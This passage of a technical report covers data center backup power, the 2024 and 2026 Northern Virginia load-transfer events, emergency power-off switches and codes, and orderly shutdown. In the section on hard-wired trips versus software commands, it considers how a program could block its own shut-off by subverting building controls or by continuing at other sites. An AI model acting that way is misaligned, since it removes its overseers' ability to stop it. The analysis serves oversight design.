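Running at 120 MW for 48 hours takes 5,760 MWh, almost 700 times what the batteries hold. Generating that much would take up to 580,000 gallons (2.2 million liters) of diesel at the NorthTown plan's rate of at most about 100 gallons per MWh. The engines would probably burn somewhat less, since that rate assumes NorthTown's tanks last only the promised 24 hours.

A large road tanker carries around 9,000 gallons (34,000 liters), so filling the example site's tanks would take about 64 deliveries. Keeping the site running at full load after that would take 32 deliveries a day, or one every 45 minutes. This is feasible if only one site has lost its supply and the surrounding region still has power. In a wide blackout, hospitals, water utilities and other data centers would need the same trucks, and the fuel depots might have no electricity for their pumps.

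Cutting the grid supply and stopping fuel deliveries would therefore shut the example site down within about two days, but only if it kept running at full load. If staff paused the jobs and let the processors idle, demand would fall to between 24 and 30 MW, and the same fuel would last eight to ten days. If the site ran only one hall, at 12 MW, the fuel would last 20 days, assuming staff could move it between tanks. A site that burns gas from a pipeline could keep running as long as the gas flowed.

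### Northern Virginia, July 22, 2026

In three accidents in Northern Virginia, many data centers went through the early part of this sequence at once. Unlike when a utility breaker opens, the grid voltage dipped for a fraction of a second and then recovered, and the data centers' own equipment disconnected them from the grid.

The largest began at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of a conductor pulled out of its metal sleeve on a 230 kV line. Dominion, the local utility, suspects that badly tightened bolts let the joint overheat. Its preliminary findings accompany Wharton's (2026) presentation, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. Wharton is an engineering manager at PJM, which operates the grid across all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

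The breakers at each end of the line disconnected the faulted line within two to three cycles of the alternating current, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. They then closed again automatically, as breakers on overhead lines usually do, because most faults on such lines, such as those caused by lightning, are brief. This fault was permanent, so each time the breakers closed, there was another short circuit and another dip in voltage across the area.

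| Time, a.m. | Event in Dominion's preliminary timeline |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | One end recloses and trips, then the other |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes a last attempt and locks out |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | Two reactors connect to bring the voltage down |

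The first wave caused the second, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. When 2,970 MW of load disconnected, the voltage in the area rose, and equipment at other sites responded by disconnecting them as well. The last two reclosing attempts came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, so the voltage dips from those attempts may also have contributed.

The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM and Dominion both put the total at about 3,800 MW. PJM Inside Lines reports the size of each wave and the total without explaining the discrepancy. The 3,800 MW figure is closer to two other measurements. Demand in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 MW between 7:56 and 7:57, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW. Demand across all of PJM fell by 3,779 MW, or almost 4 percent, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

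Some sites may have returned to the grid between the waves, which would make the net drop smaller than the sum. That cannot fully explain the discrepancy, because PJM's lower reading is from 7:56:45, almost a minute before the second wave, when only 2,970 MW should have been missing. The clocks or measurement methods probably differ, so 3,800 MW is a reasonable round figure, and none of the numbers should be treated as accurate to four digits.

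Some data centers stayed connected through the same dips. Dominion's two large data center areas in Northern Virginia, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have maximum loads totaling about 6,430 MW. Those maxima do not all occur at the same time, so the load that morning was probably lower, and the sites that transferred accounted for at least 60 percent of it.

After the sudden loss of demand, power plants were briefly producing more than their customers used. The surplus sped up their generators, raising the frequency across the network from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Voltage rose too, because lines lose less voltage when they carry less current. To lower it, automatic controls and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and connected reactors, which reduce it. Nearby power plants also helped by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that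 supports voltage without doing any work.

PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. Sensors detected voltage disturbances from Washington to Chicago (McLaughlin, 2026, *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*). The frequency spike spread across the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that covers most of eastern North America, and conditions took longer than usual to return to normal (Henry, *Large Load Risk*). After the Virginia events, utilities received complaints about flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators (Shaver, 2026, *Data Centers Are Already Stressing the Grid. Regulators Are Playing Catch-up*). No large power failure followed.

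Dominion found that one data center fed current back into the fault during the July event. Motors can do this briefly as they slow down, and so can generators or batteries that are still connected to the line. Interlocks like the one planned for NorthTown are meant to keep generators and the grid apart, but after opening a utility breaker, a crew still has to test the line for voltage before touching it.

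### July 10, 2024, and the counting schemes

Two years earlier, at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on another 230 kV line. An arrester diverts lightning surges to the ground, and this one left a permanent short circuit. The breakers at each end of the line tried three times to reclose, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During each fault, the voltage in the affected area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

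All six dips together lasted about a third of a second. About 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid, and most of it stayed off for hours. NERC found that all of this load belonged to data centers and that utility equipment had disconnected none of it. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports that the load was connected at about 60 points across 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 MW.

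The owners told NERC that their sites had transferred to backup power, but that did not explain why the load did not return to the grid. A conventional battery UPS, whether a central unit of 2 to 5 MW or a unit of 3 to 4 kW inside a rack, returns its load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. With either kind and no other controls, demand should have dipped six times and recovered each time.

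NERC identified two reasons why it had not. Diesel rotary units usually stay on their engines until someone transfers the load back by hand. Many sites also had a control scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, if the scheme counts three within a minute, it moves the site to backup power until staff reconnect the site manually. An operator might reasonably want this, because repeated dips suggest that the grid supply is unreliable, and each one draws on the batteries again.

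On July 10 the third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the line's reclosing sequence interacted with these schemes. Each system worked as intended, but they were not designed to work together.

The timing in 2026 was very similar. The line tripped and reclosed over 81 seconds, and the first 2,970 MW of load left the grid 24 seconds after the initial fault, after at least four voltage dips. If one dip had been enough, most of the load should have left at the start. Counting schemes are therefore probably part of the explanation, although PJM has so far attributed the transfer only to how the sites respond to voltage disturbances.

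| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Lightning arrester | Conductor joint |
| Time from first fault to last | 82 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Return to the grid | After hours, for most of the load | Within 30 minutes |

The 2024 event disturbed the grid less. Frequency settled in about four minutes, and voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal before operators removed capacitor banks to lower it.

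A transfer on February 17, 2025, came between the two. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, but *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW for what appears to be the same event. Rice of Dominion writes in *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads* that faults on 230 kV lines had caused such transfers and that the resulting voltage spikes had to be corrected manually.

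Engineers disagree about whether the data centers should have disconnected at all. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's Operating Committee, said that they are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames a lack of coordination. Savalia says that moving to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while a rack losing power can be very expensive, so each operator has good reason to choose cautious settings. This becomes a problem when operators copy the same design from campus to campus and thousands of devices respond together.

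Both have a point, because the UPS and the counting scheme do different things. Data center representatives told NERC that their designs follow the ITIC curve, an industry chart of the voltage dips that computer equipment should withstand. It allows voltage below 70 percent of normal for at most 20 milliseconds. The 2024 dips were deeper and lasted at least twice as long. Even if they were somewhat milder inside the buildings than on the transmission line, it was reasonable for a UPS to take over briefly. Staying on diesel for hours after the grid has recovered is much harder to justify. *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) says PJM now wants sites to stay connected through such disturbances. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that PJM and NERC sent separate proposals to the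 federal regulator in November.

When a site's grid supply is cut and later restored, the site may therefore return to grid power slowly and unevenly. Conventional UPS units and automatic transfer switches could bring some halls back within minutes, while others might run on diesel until a technician transferred them by hand. NERC warns that large loads need to return at a controlled rate, because a sudden jump in demand can also disturb the grid.

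### Whether the computers kept running

The data centers that dropped off the grid in July 2026 had switched to their own power, and their computers appear to have kept working. PJM Inside Lines describes the load as having tripped "offline", which is true only in the sense that the grid was no longer supplying it.

The best evidence that generators carried the computers is how long the load stayed off the grid. In 2024, about 1,260 MW was off the grid for hours. UPS batteries last only minutes, so generators must have been supplying the computers unless the computers had stopped. The owners described a transfer to backup power to NERC, not a shutdown. In 2026, the load was off the grid for up to 30 minutes, which is also longer than a typical UPS battery lasts. Carrying 3,800 MW would have taken almost 1,300 generators of the size used at the example site.

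In POWER Magazine, Savalia describes such a transfer from inside the building. A switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the UPS begins to draw on its battery, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility continues without losing a transaction. Savalia calls the July event thousands of small successes at once. Savalia is an engineer describing how the equipment behaves when it works, and Savalia's employer runs many data centers, so the account does not establish that every site kept running.

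PJM, Dominion and NERC report no loss of computing in their accounts of these events, but they measure the grid, not the servers, so they could have missed a small loss. If 1 percent of the load in July 2026 had failed to transfer to backup power, about 38 MW of equipment would have shut down, equivalent to roughly three halls at the example site. The customers of those halls would have known, but grid instruments would have recorded the same fall in demand whether the equipment moved to backup power or shut down.

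People would probably have noticed a much larger failure. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and Dominion says its two main data center areas handle 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. That figure is difficult to verify, but even if the true share is far lower, losing 3,800 MW of computing there would have disrupted online services in many countries.

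The events are therefore good evidence that backup power works across dozens of sites for minutes to a few hours, but they don't show whether it would last into a second or third day on diesel. If the sites that left the grid in July 2026 had run on diesel for 24 hours at NorthTown's rate of consumption, they would have needed up to nine million gallons, or about 1,000 tanker loads. A region might easily manage a short transfer that large but be unable to support a long one.

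PJM trusts the transfer to backup power enough to want to use it deliberately. In May 2026, it asked the US energy secretary for authority to order data centers onto their backup generators during a shortage, so that homes could keep their power (PJM, 2026). Such an order would reduce demand on the grid without interrupting the computing.

### Sites where the cut works at once

If the example site had no batteries or generators, opening the utility breakers would stop its computers in about 20 milliseconds, when the energy in their power supplies ran out. Most of the GPUs at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta should stop about as quickly, unless the site's energy storage happens to keep them running for a while.

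Such a site is also more exposed to accidents. The shortest fault on July 10, 2024, lasted 42 milliseconds, twice as long as a server's power supply can usually keep the server running without input power. A similar dip could stop a hall of unprotected computers, even if the grid recovered before anyone could react.

A site with its own power plant does not have to wait for anything to start. If the turbines or engines can carry the whole load and the controls separate the site from the grid cleanly, the site keeps running. If the turbines or engines cannot carry the whole load, the site must shed some of it within seconds or risk losing the rest. A site with no grid connection has no utility breaker to open.

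## The emergency power-off switch

An emergency power-off (EPO) control is usually a large red button beside an exit in the data hall. It cuts the supply much closer to the computers than the utility breakers do, at points that power from the grid, the generators and the batteries must all pass through. Opening only the utility breakers leaves the computers running on the batteries and generators.

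An emergency power-off button operates a breaker, which may be in another room. Schneider Electric's *Understanding EPO and its Downtime Risks* (2015) notes that one control may serve a single machine or an entire installation. It gives the switch's formal name as "disconnecting means," though strictly that term refers to the breaker. American electrical rules have called the button a "remote disconnect control" since 2011, according to EC&M's *The 2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*.

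### What happens when somebody presses the button

The button either starts or stops the current in a low-voltage control circuit. In one common design, pressing it sends current to a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker by releasing its spring. In the other, current flows until the button is pressed. Riello UPS's *When Should You Use Emergency Power Off (EPO) With A UPS System* describes this second design, a normally closed circuit, as typical for a UPS.

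If a wire breaks in a shunt-trip circuit, the button stops working, and nobody may notice until the next test. In a normally closed circuit, a broken wire shuts down the room. A designer therefore has to choose between a button that might fail in a fire and one that might cut the power when there is no emergency.

The control has to open breakers on both the A side and the B side. It also has to send the UPS its own EPO signal, because the UPS would otherwise run the computers from its battery. This signal shuts down the inverter and disconnects the battery, and the static bypass must not be able to take over.

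Even one manufacturer's products differ in how they respond to an emergency power-off signal. According to APC's *Symmetra PX1-PX2; What happens when PX1, PX2 and 250/500K PX is EPO'd*, the signal cuts the output power of the smaller Symmetra PX models. On the 100-kilowatt model, it trips only the battery breakers, and the customer has to add an optional trip to the upstream breaker to turn off the input power. Without that trip, the UPS would stay connected to the grid.

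The generators usually don't start, because the grid voltage is still present at their transfer switches. Some EPO circuits stop them anyway, in case they are already running.

The room's dedicated air conditioning stops at the same time, and metal flaps in the air ducts, called dampers, close. This keeps smoke from spreading and extinguishing gas from escaping.

A low-voltage breaker typically opens within about a tenth of a second after the signal. Unless the designer has added a delay, the computers in the zone stop in well under a second. They have no time to save anything, so an EPO is a poor way to turn off a healthy site. TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button* warns that restarting can take longer because the computers did not shut down properly.

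### What stays live

The emergency power-off button in one UC San Diego server room cuts power to every circuit in the room, according to the university's page *Emergency Power Off*. American rules require less. EC&M's 2011 article explains that lighting and other equipment useful to firefighters can stay on, and the cables that feed the power distribution units can stay live. A distribution cabinet in the room can therefore still have live terminals after someone presses the button.

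Computers with their own batteries can also keep running. IBM's *Computer room emergency power off* describes a machine with an integrated battery that takes over when the room's EPO operates, unless an installer has connected the room's circuit to the machine's own EPO panel. Racks with built-in batteries at newer AI sites raise the same problem on a much larger scale, since each battery needs its own trip. Network carriers often keep equipment with separate batteries in a customer's building, and that equipment may stay on too.

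| Equipment | Usual state after somebody presses the hall's button |
|---|---|
| Servers fed only from the A and B sides | Off |
| Servers or racks with their own batteries | On until the batteries run out, unless they have a link to the EPO |
| Carrier equipment with its own batteries | On, unless it has a link to the EPO |
| Lighting and fire alarms | Usually on |
| Cables and switchgear upstream of the open breakers | Live |
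| UPS battery cells | Charged, behind an open breaker |
| Other halls | Running normally |

The hall is therefore not de-energized, and a technician still has to test for voltage before touching anything.

### The Pentagon fire and NFPA 75

On July 2, 1959, a fire broke out in a US Air Force computer room in the Pentagon's basement. Fueled mostly by magnetic tape, it burned for more than five hours and damaged 4,000 square feet. The room had no sprinklers, according to TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010). Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Updates, changes to NFPA 75 affect data centers* gives an estimated $30 million in damage to the building and computers, while TechTarget's definition of an EPO gives just over $6 million. The two figures may count different losses.

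The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body that writes fire and electrical codes, responded with the standard now called NFPA 75, which its members adopted tentatively in 1961 and officially in 1962. Richard Schlosser, a data center designer who spent a week in a library tracing the EPO requirement, told TechTarget that Congress had asked for rules after the fire and that the new rules included a kill switch.

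Donelan (2021), in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, gives IBM a larger role. According to Donelan, IBM introduced the button in its construction specifications in the 1950s because it wanted to use unusual wiring methods for its mainframes. Insurers also wanted to protect machines that could cost more than the building around them. Both accounts can be true if the NFPA adopted a device that IBM was already using. But Donelan was writing from memory on a mailing list, so Schlosser's account of how the button got into the codes is probably more reliable.

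Many computer rooms have a system that floods the room with gas to put out a fire. The 2013 edition of NFPA 75 requires that releasing the gas automatically disconnect all electronic equipment, unless a risk assessment shows a need for continuous power. Cutting the power can limit the spread of a fire and help the gas put it out, according to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*. The standard has legal force only where a local government has adopted it.

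### Why many sites can lawfully have no button

The best-known EPO requirement is in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code (NEC), which the NFPA also publishes and which American states and cities adopt into law. The article requires a button only if the owner chooses to use its more lenient wiring rules, though people often read it as requiring one in every computer room.

In older data halls, cooling air flows under a raised floor, and the cables often run through the same space. A cable fire there could spread smoke through the whole room. The NEC's general rules therefore bar some kinds of plastic-coated wiring from spaces that carry air, and they require installers to fasten cables in place.

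Article 645 relaxes these rules for computer rooms. Installers can use flexible, coated conduit under the floor, leave many cables unfastened and plug equipment into outlets there with ordinary supply cords up to 15 feet long. Staff can then move racks without much rewiring.

In exchange, the room has to meet six conditions. It must have a way to disconnect both the computers and the air conditioning. It must also have its own air conditioning, or dampers that seal it off, and fire-resistant walls, floors and ceilings. A testing laboratory must have listed the equipment, only qualified people may enter, and the room may not contain unrelated electrical equipment.

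The six conditions and the EPO requirement do not apply to an owner who follows the general wiring rules. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* points out that many data centers now run cables in overhead trays and may not need the relaxed under-floor rules. Donelan, who designs data centers without the button, reports that several technology companies have copied this approach, though it is unclear at how many sites.

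Many data center rooms probably have an emergency power-off (EPO) button that the law did not require. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, jar546, a building official, admits to having enforced the EPO rule for years without checking whether it applied. In that time, no designer objected that the room already met the ordinary wiring rules.

### The 2011 changes

Until 2011, a room that used Article 645 had to have its controls at the principal exit doors, where people leaving in a hurry were most likely to touch them. Members of Uptime Institute and AFCOM, an association of data center managers, began campaigning in 2007 to change this rule. They first tried to win over the fire service, because large companies had already pressed the NFPA to change it and failed.

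The 2011 edition stated plainly that Article 645 is optional. It also let owners put the controls anywhere the local code official approves, such as a security center staffed at all hours, as long as authorized staff and emergency crews can reach them in a fire. The edition defined a zone as a physically identifiable area with dedicated power and cooling, so a large room may have several zones with separate controls.

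The largest change was an exemption for a "critical operations data system", meaning one that has to run continuously for public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. Such a system needs no remote control at all if the site meets five further conditions:

- an approved procedure for removing power and stopping air movement in the room or zone;
- qualified staff available at all times to advise emergency crews on how to disconnect it;
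- smoke detection;
- a suitable fire suppression system;
- approved types of signal cable under the floor.

Nearly any commercial data center could seek the exemption on grounds of "business continuity," although the local official has to agree. An exempt data center doesn't need the button, but its staff must still be able to cut the power by following the procedure, which could take minutes instead of less than a second.

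### Current rules in the United States and Europe

The 2026 edition of the NEC keeps this arrangement. Comparing its draft with the 2023 text, jar546 found that the six conditions had moved from section 645.4 to 645.5 almost unchanged. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Summary of Significant 2026 NEC Changes* (2026) lists no change to Article 645. States adopt new editions at different times, so an older one may apply to a particular site.

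Two smaller changes concern remote controls in general. NFPA (2024) records that the responsible panel removed the tag linking the term "remote disconnect control" to Article 645 because it expects to use the term elsewhere in the code. Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure* explains that a remote control may operate the disconnect for a building's main supply but does not count as the disconnect, so there must still be an actual switch or breaker.

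A larger change could come in the next edition of NFPA 75. In a public proposal published in NFPA (2026), Lee Kaiser of ORR Protection Systems, a fire protection company, suggests applying the standard to any computer area above 1,000 square feet, 500 kilowatts in total or 30 kilowatts in a single rack. At present, whether the standard applies depends on a risk assessment, and Kaiser thinks these assessments are often done poorly. Each hall at the example site has an IT load of 10 MW, twenty times the proposed threshold for total power. Kelly Nicolello of the testing company UL Solutions asked the committee to give immediate attention to 800-volt direct-current systems. The committee may reject these proposals.

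According to EPI's *The computer room of a data center does not have an EPO*, the TIA-942 standard requires an emergency power-off (EPO) switch only where the local authority requires one.

European guidance discourages EPO switches more openly. The current data center power standard from CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, is *EN 50600-2-2:2019*, which already has a clause on EPO. The draft of its replacement, *prEN 50600-2-2:2026*, leaves the need for a switch to national or local rules and a risk analysis. Any switch must have at least a cover that a person lifts before pressing it. The draft also recommends that "the use of EPO switches should be avoided." This could mean installing them or pressing them, but either way the committee regards the switch as a last resort. The draft is still open for comment and may change.

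### Firefighters and operators

Firefighters want a quick way to cut the power because water conducts electricity and a live fault can keep reigniting a fire. Once the power is off, they can treat an electrical fire as an ordinary one. A labeled button by the door lets them cut the power without knowing the wiring of a building they may never have seen before. Schlosser told TechTarget that giving up the button felt to the fire service like "a big step backwards from a life safety perspective".

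A button is also useful to people who work in the room. UC San Diego tells anyone who sees fire, smoke or incoming water to look for technical staff first and to press the button if none are available.

Operators worry about the switch being triggered when there is no fire, which is much more common. EC&M's 2011 article reports that accidental and malicious activations cause almost ten times as many disruptions as legitimate use. It lists human error, faulty wiring, sabotage and short circuits during maintenance among the causes. King (2017), in *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of Failure*, adds that people sometimes mistake the button for a door release. Such mistakes are expensive because one button disconnects both power paths in a data center whose owner may have paid for two complete paths to every server.

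The ten-to-one figure deserves some caution. It draws on data from AFCOM and Uptime, whose members were campaigning to change the rule, and one of the article's two authors worked for Schneider Electric, which sells UPS equipment. Fires in computer rooms are also rare, so even a few accidents a year across the industry would outnumber the legitimate uses. The ratio compares only the number of events, so it leaves out how much a fast cut-off might save in a serious fire.

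The 2011 compromise seems reasonable for a large site with trained staff on duty at all hours. It would be unwise at a small site where the only qualified person goes home at night, which is presumably why the exemption requires continuous staffing. In some large fires, crews have had to cut power to the whole site, and a button for a single room would not have been enough.

### New York, August 29, 2021

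The best-documented accidental activation stopped about half of New York's subway. It happened at the Rail Control Center, where staff direct trains. The state hired two engineering firms, HDR and WSP, to investigate.

At 8:25 p.m. the utility's supply dipped for a few milliseconds, and several pieces of mechanical equipment at the center stopped. The backup system took over, and the dip alone could not explain the later outage, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button*. At 9:06 p.m. somebody apparently pressed the EPO button on one of the building's power distribution units, and everything connected to that unit lost power.

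Staff reset the unit's breakers at 10:30 p.m., 84 minutes later, and needed another 45 minutes to return all the center's systems to normal. Recovery therefore took more than two hours, although the cut itself probably took less than a second. Newsday reported that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains. Many climbed down and walked along the tracks, and service could not resume until emergency crews had searched the tunnels. Bloomberg put the whole disruption at five hours.

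Nobody is on record as seeing anyone press the button. WSP's *New York City Transit Rail Control Center Power Outage Issue* (2021) calls a button press the "most likely cause" of the outage, based on equipment logs and the manufacturer's assessment. The button had no protective cover at the time. Janno Lieber, then acting head of the transit authority, told CBS News that someone appeared to have pressed it by accident.

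Both firms criticized the slow recovery. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that HDR blamed how the center organized its maintenance staff and the lack of a proper system for monitoring its power distribution. Without such a system, staff would have had trouble telling whether someone had pressed the button or a machine had failed. Event logs do not always show the difference either. APC notes that its smaller Symmetra PX models do not log an EPO activation.

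### Two activations at Trinity

Trinity Information Services, a healthcare company in Michigan, had two unwanted emergency power-off (EPO) activations at the same data center. The first happened on Easter Sunday in 2003, when the building was new and staff were starting to bring clinical programs online. The building had EPO buttons throughout.

The facilities manager, Tom Roberts, persuaded the local fire marshal to let the company keep the EPO system in bypass, so that pressing a button would do nothing until staff enabled the system. The EPO still cut the power again in 2008, because the building's drawings were wrong and part of the circuit looped around the bypass. TechTarget's account doesn't give the length of either outage.

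Roberts's bypass failed to keep the power on. A similar wiring error could just as easily prevent the button from cutting the power in a fire, so neither the button nor the bypass is reliable until someone has tested the circuit as built.

### Preventing accidents without disabling the button

The simplest protection is a hinged cover, preferably with an alarm that sounds when someone lifts it. EPI also recommends watching the button with a camera. Some countries allow only a raised ring around the button, because lifting a full cover might delay someone in an emergency. A clear label and moving the button well away from the door release also help.

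Two-step designs require a person to press two buttons together, or to turn a key before pressing. Other designs add a delay of a few seconds, during which an alarm sounds and staff can cancel the shutdown. These measures prevent more accidents than a cover, but they make the button harder to use for someone unfamiliar with it. Keeping the button in a locked room has the same disadvantage unless the fire crew can get a key.

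Technicians need a bypass to test the button and its wiring without stopping the computers. While the bypass is on, the button may light a lamp or register on a panel, but it does not open the breakers. If someone forgets to remove the bypass, the button looks normal but won't cut the power, so the bypass should set off a warning that stays on until the test is over. A full test has to open the breakers, which staff can do before a hall goes into service or during a planned shutdown.

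Resetting the switch should also be deliberate. At UC San Diego, staff must confirm that the cause of the shutdown is gone and then use a key before restoring power.

### Hard-wired trips and software commands

An EPO can be started by other systems as well as by hand. A fire alarm panel can do it automatically, and at UC San Diego so can sensors for smoke, excessive heat or water under the floor. Riello and EPI also list building management software as a possible trigger. This software runs on ordinary computers and lets staff monitor and control a building's power, cooling and other equipment over a network.

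From the outside, a button and a command on a screen may produce the same result, but they depend on different things.

| | Hard-wired trip | Command through building software |
|---|---|---|
| Path of the signal | Button, dedicated wires, relays, trip coil | Workstation, network, server, controller, trip coil |
| What has to work | The wiring, the breaker and, for a shunt trip, a source of control power | All of the equipment in the path, the software and the user's login |
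| Who can use it | Anyone who can reach the button | Anyone with access rights, possibly from far away |
| Effect of a broken link | No trip or an immediate trip, depending on the design | Usually none, so the computers keep running |

With software, one operator could send commands to many rooms at once and have the servers save their work before the breakers open. But CENELEC's draft requires each device in the power system to work without central control. If the central system fails, the devices must carry on in a way that does not disrupt the data center. That is the safe outcome for an operator trying to keep computers on, but it means that somebody trying to turn them off cannot do so by disabling the control system.

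A program running in a data hall could block its own shut-off only if it could affect something between the person pressing the switch and the breaker. A fully hard-wired circuit has no software on that path, so the program cannot stop the current in the coil or hold the breaker closed.

A command sent through building software passes through several computers. If the program or an intruder controlled one of them, it could discard the command or falsely report that a breaker had opened. Most programs have no access to the building's controls, and good network design keeps it that way, but that protection depends on correct settings as well as wiring.

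The wires from a red button may lead to a programmable controller that determines what happens next, and many UPS units use internal electronics to carry out the command. The presence of a button therefore doesn't prove that the circuit is hard-wired. To confirm that the shutdown works independently of such controllers and electronics, an engineer has to follow the circuit from the button to each breaker and battery, and check whether software can close the breakers again afterward. A trip that stays latched until someone resets it with a key at the equipment prevents software from doing so.

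One proposal for NFPA 75 addresses part of this problem. Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers suggested a cybersecurity chapter that would separate the network for electrical and cooling controls from customers' systems. Equipment with no network connection that accepts no new software would not have to meet a minimum level of cybersecurity. A simple button, relay and coil would presumably be exempt.

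Even a fully independent circuit works only if someone is willing to press the button and can reach it. It also cuts power only to the computers in its own zone, so a program running in several halls or at several sites could continue elsewhere.

### How many buttons the example site would need

If each of the example site's ten halls has its own power and cooling, the site would have at least ten zones. Each button would cut power to 10 MW of IT load. By the Argonne ratios, a hall has about 16 UPS modules and 48 power distribution units, so one button might have to trip between 30 and 50 breakers, depending on where the designer chooses to disconnect the power.

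There could easily be more zones. If each hall's UPS and battery rooms had a separate control, there would be about 20. If the designer treated each of a hall's four power pods as a zone and divided the cooling to match, there would be 40. There could also be none if the owner had followed the ordinary wiring rules or obtained the exemption for critical operations. Staff would then have to open at least 20 power paths by hand.

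If it took three minutes to get from each hall to the next, one person would need almost half an hour to press all ten buttons and stop every computer. Ten people in contact by phone could do it in seconds. Both utility feeds would still be live afterward, the UPS batteries would still hold most of their charge, and all 44 generators would be ready to start.

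## Shutting a site down in order and confirming that it is off

In a planned shutdown, staff stop the software first, then the computers, then the cooling, and disconnect the power sources last. They follow this order because each stage relies on equipment that a later stage turns off. For example, a server cannot save its work to storage that has already stopped.

The most detailed shutdown instructions come from supercomputing centers, which regularly shut down for electrical maintenance, and from their suppliers. HPE's *System Power Off Procedures* covers the Cray EX, a liquid-cooled supercomputer. It leaves the building's electrical equipment to each site's own procedures, so the order given here for generators, batteries and utility feeds is based on how that equipment works.

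### Stopping the work

HPE tells staff to check the system's health and collect system information before they turn anything off. A weak power supply can run for months and then fail to restart. Without a record from before the shutdown, staff could not tell whether the shutdown had caused the fault.

The next step is to stop new work from arriving. On a supercomputer or training cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns jobs to servers, and if it keeps running, it will give each server a new job as soon as the previous one ends. Harvard's research computing group, FASRC, uses a shared data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts. According to FASRC's *2024 MGHPCC power downtime*, staff there stop the scheduler, cancel running jobs and keep pending ones in the queue.

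Before a site shuts down, an online service has to send its users elsewhere. Meta does this for a whole region, its term for a group of data center buildings that share power and network connections (Meta, 2023). Engineers route traffic to other regions and make the database copies there the primary ones. If they skipped this, users would get errors, and the newest entries might exist only on machines about to stop.

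Running jobs then save their state. A training checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters might be 14 terabytes, because the software stores several numbers for each parameter. Storage that accepts 100 gigabytes per second could write it in less than two and a half minutes. A job that skips this step has to resume from its last routine checkpoint, or start over if it has none.

### Idle power

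Stopping the jobs is the fastest step in a shutdown and the easiest to reverse. Power demand falls within seconds, and Mughees and colleagues note that it can recover just as quickly. It falls only to the idle level of 20 to 25 percent, or 24 to 30 MW at the example site, because idle chips still use power to keep their memory and circuits ready, and the fans, pumps, network switches and UPS units keep running.

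Power use at some sites would not drop even that far. According to the data center developer Crusoe, operators can keep GPU power steady during training by filling the pauses with dummy calculations or by setting a minimum power level in the chip's firmware, often 80 to 90 percent of its rated power. If either method stayed active after the real work ended, the site would still look busy on a power meter.

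A low reading can also be misleading. If two halls at the example site ran at full load and the other eight were off, the site would draw about 24 MW, the same as if all ten halls were idle.

### Halting the machines

HPE shuts down the compute servers first, then the file systems, then the cabinets that hold them, and finally the management servers that control everything else. Before cutting power to the cabinets, staff also save the management network's switch settings, since they might otherwise have to rebuild those settings by hand.

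Staff shut down compute servers before storage because the servers may still be writing files, which could be left half written if storage stopped first. Where the two share a cabinet, HPE tells staff to leave the cabinet's power on until the file system has shut down cleanly. Advanced Clustering's *Power on/off cluster*, a manual for smaller systems, warns that servers with mirrored disks may have trouble starting again if staff use the wrong shutdown command.

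The management servers go last because they send the shutdown commands. In Meta's first test of a planned regional shutdown, Twine, the software that starts and stops programs across a region, responded to the same shutdown signal as everything else. It stopped too early, leaving programs running with nothing to shut them down. Meta later let Twine's own services ignore that signal.

The commands themselves take minutes. By default, HPE's tool waits 120 seconds for the cabinets to respond and 300 seconds for the management servers. Staff can lengthen the cabinet wait if some cabinets do not respond. In the sample output in HPE's *Shut Down and Power Off the Management Kubernetes Cluster*, some programs are still running after the first attempt to stop them, so the tool tries again. Staff can halt a thousand racks at about the same time because the commands travel over the network, but someone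 has to deal with each rack that does not respond.

In NVIDIA's *Rack Reboot Sequence* for its large GPU racks, staff halt the compute servers, then the switches that link the GPUs, and then cut AC power to the rack's power supplies. They must wait at least three minutes for the capacitors in those supplies to discharge before turning the power back on.

### Removing cooling and power

The cooling stays on until the computers have stopped and cooled down. For example, a rack that weighs 1,500 kilograms and is 30°C warmer than its coolant holds roughly 22 megajoules of heat, which a cooling loop sized for 100 kilowatts can remove in about four minutes. Before stopping a pump, staff have to check what else it serves, because one coolant unit may supply several racks.

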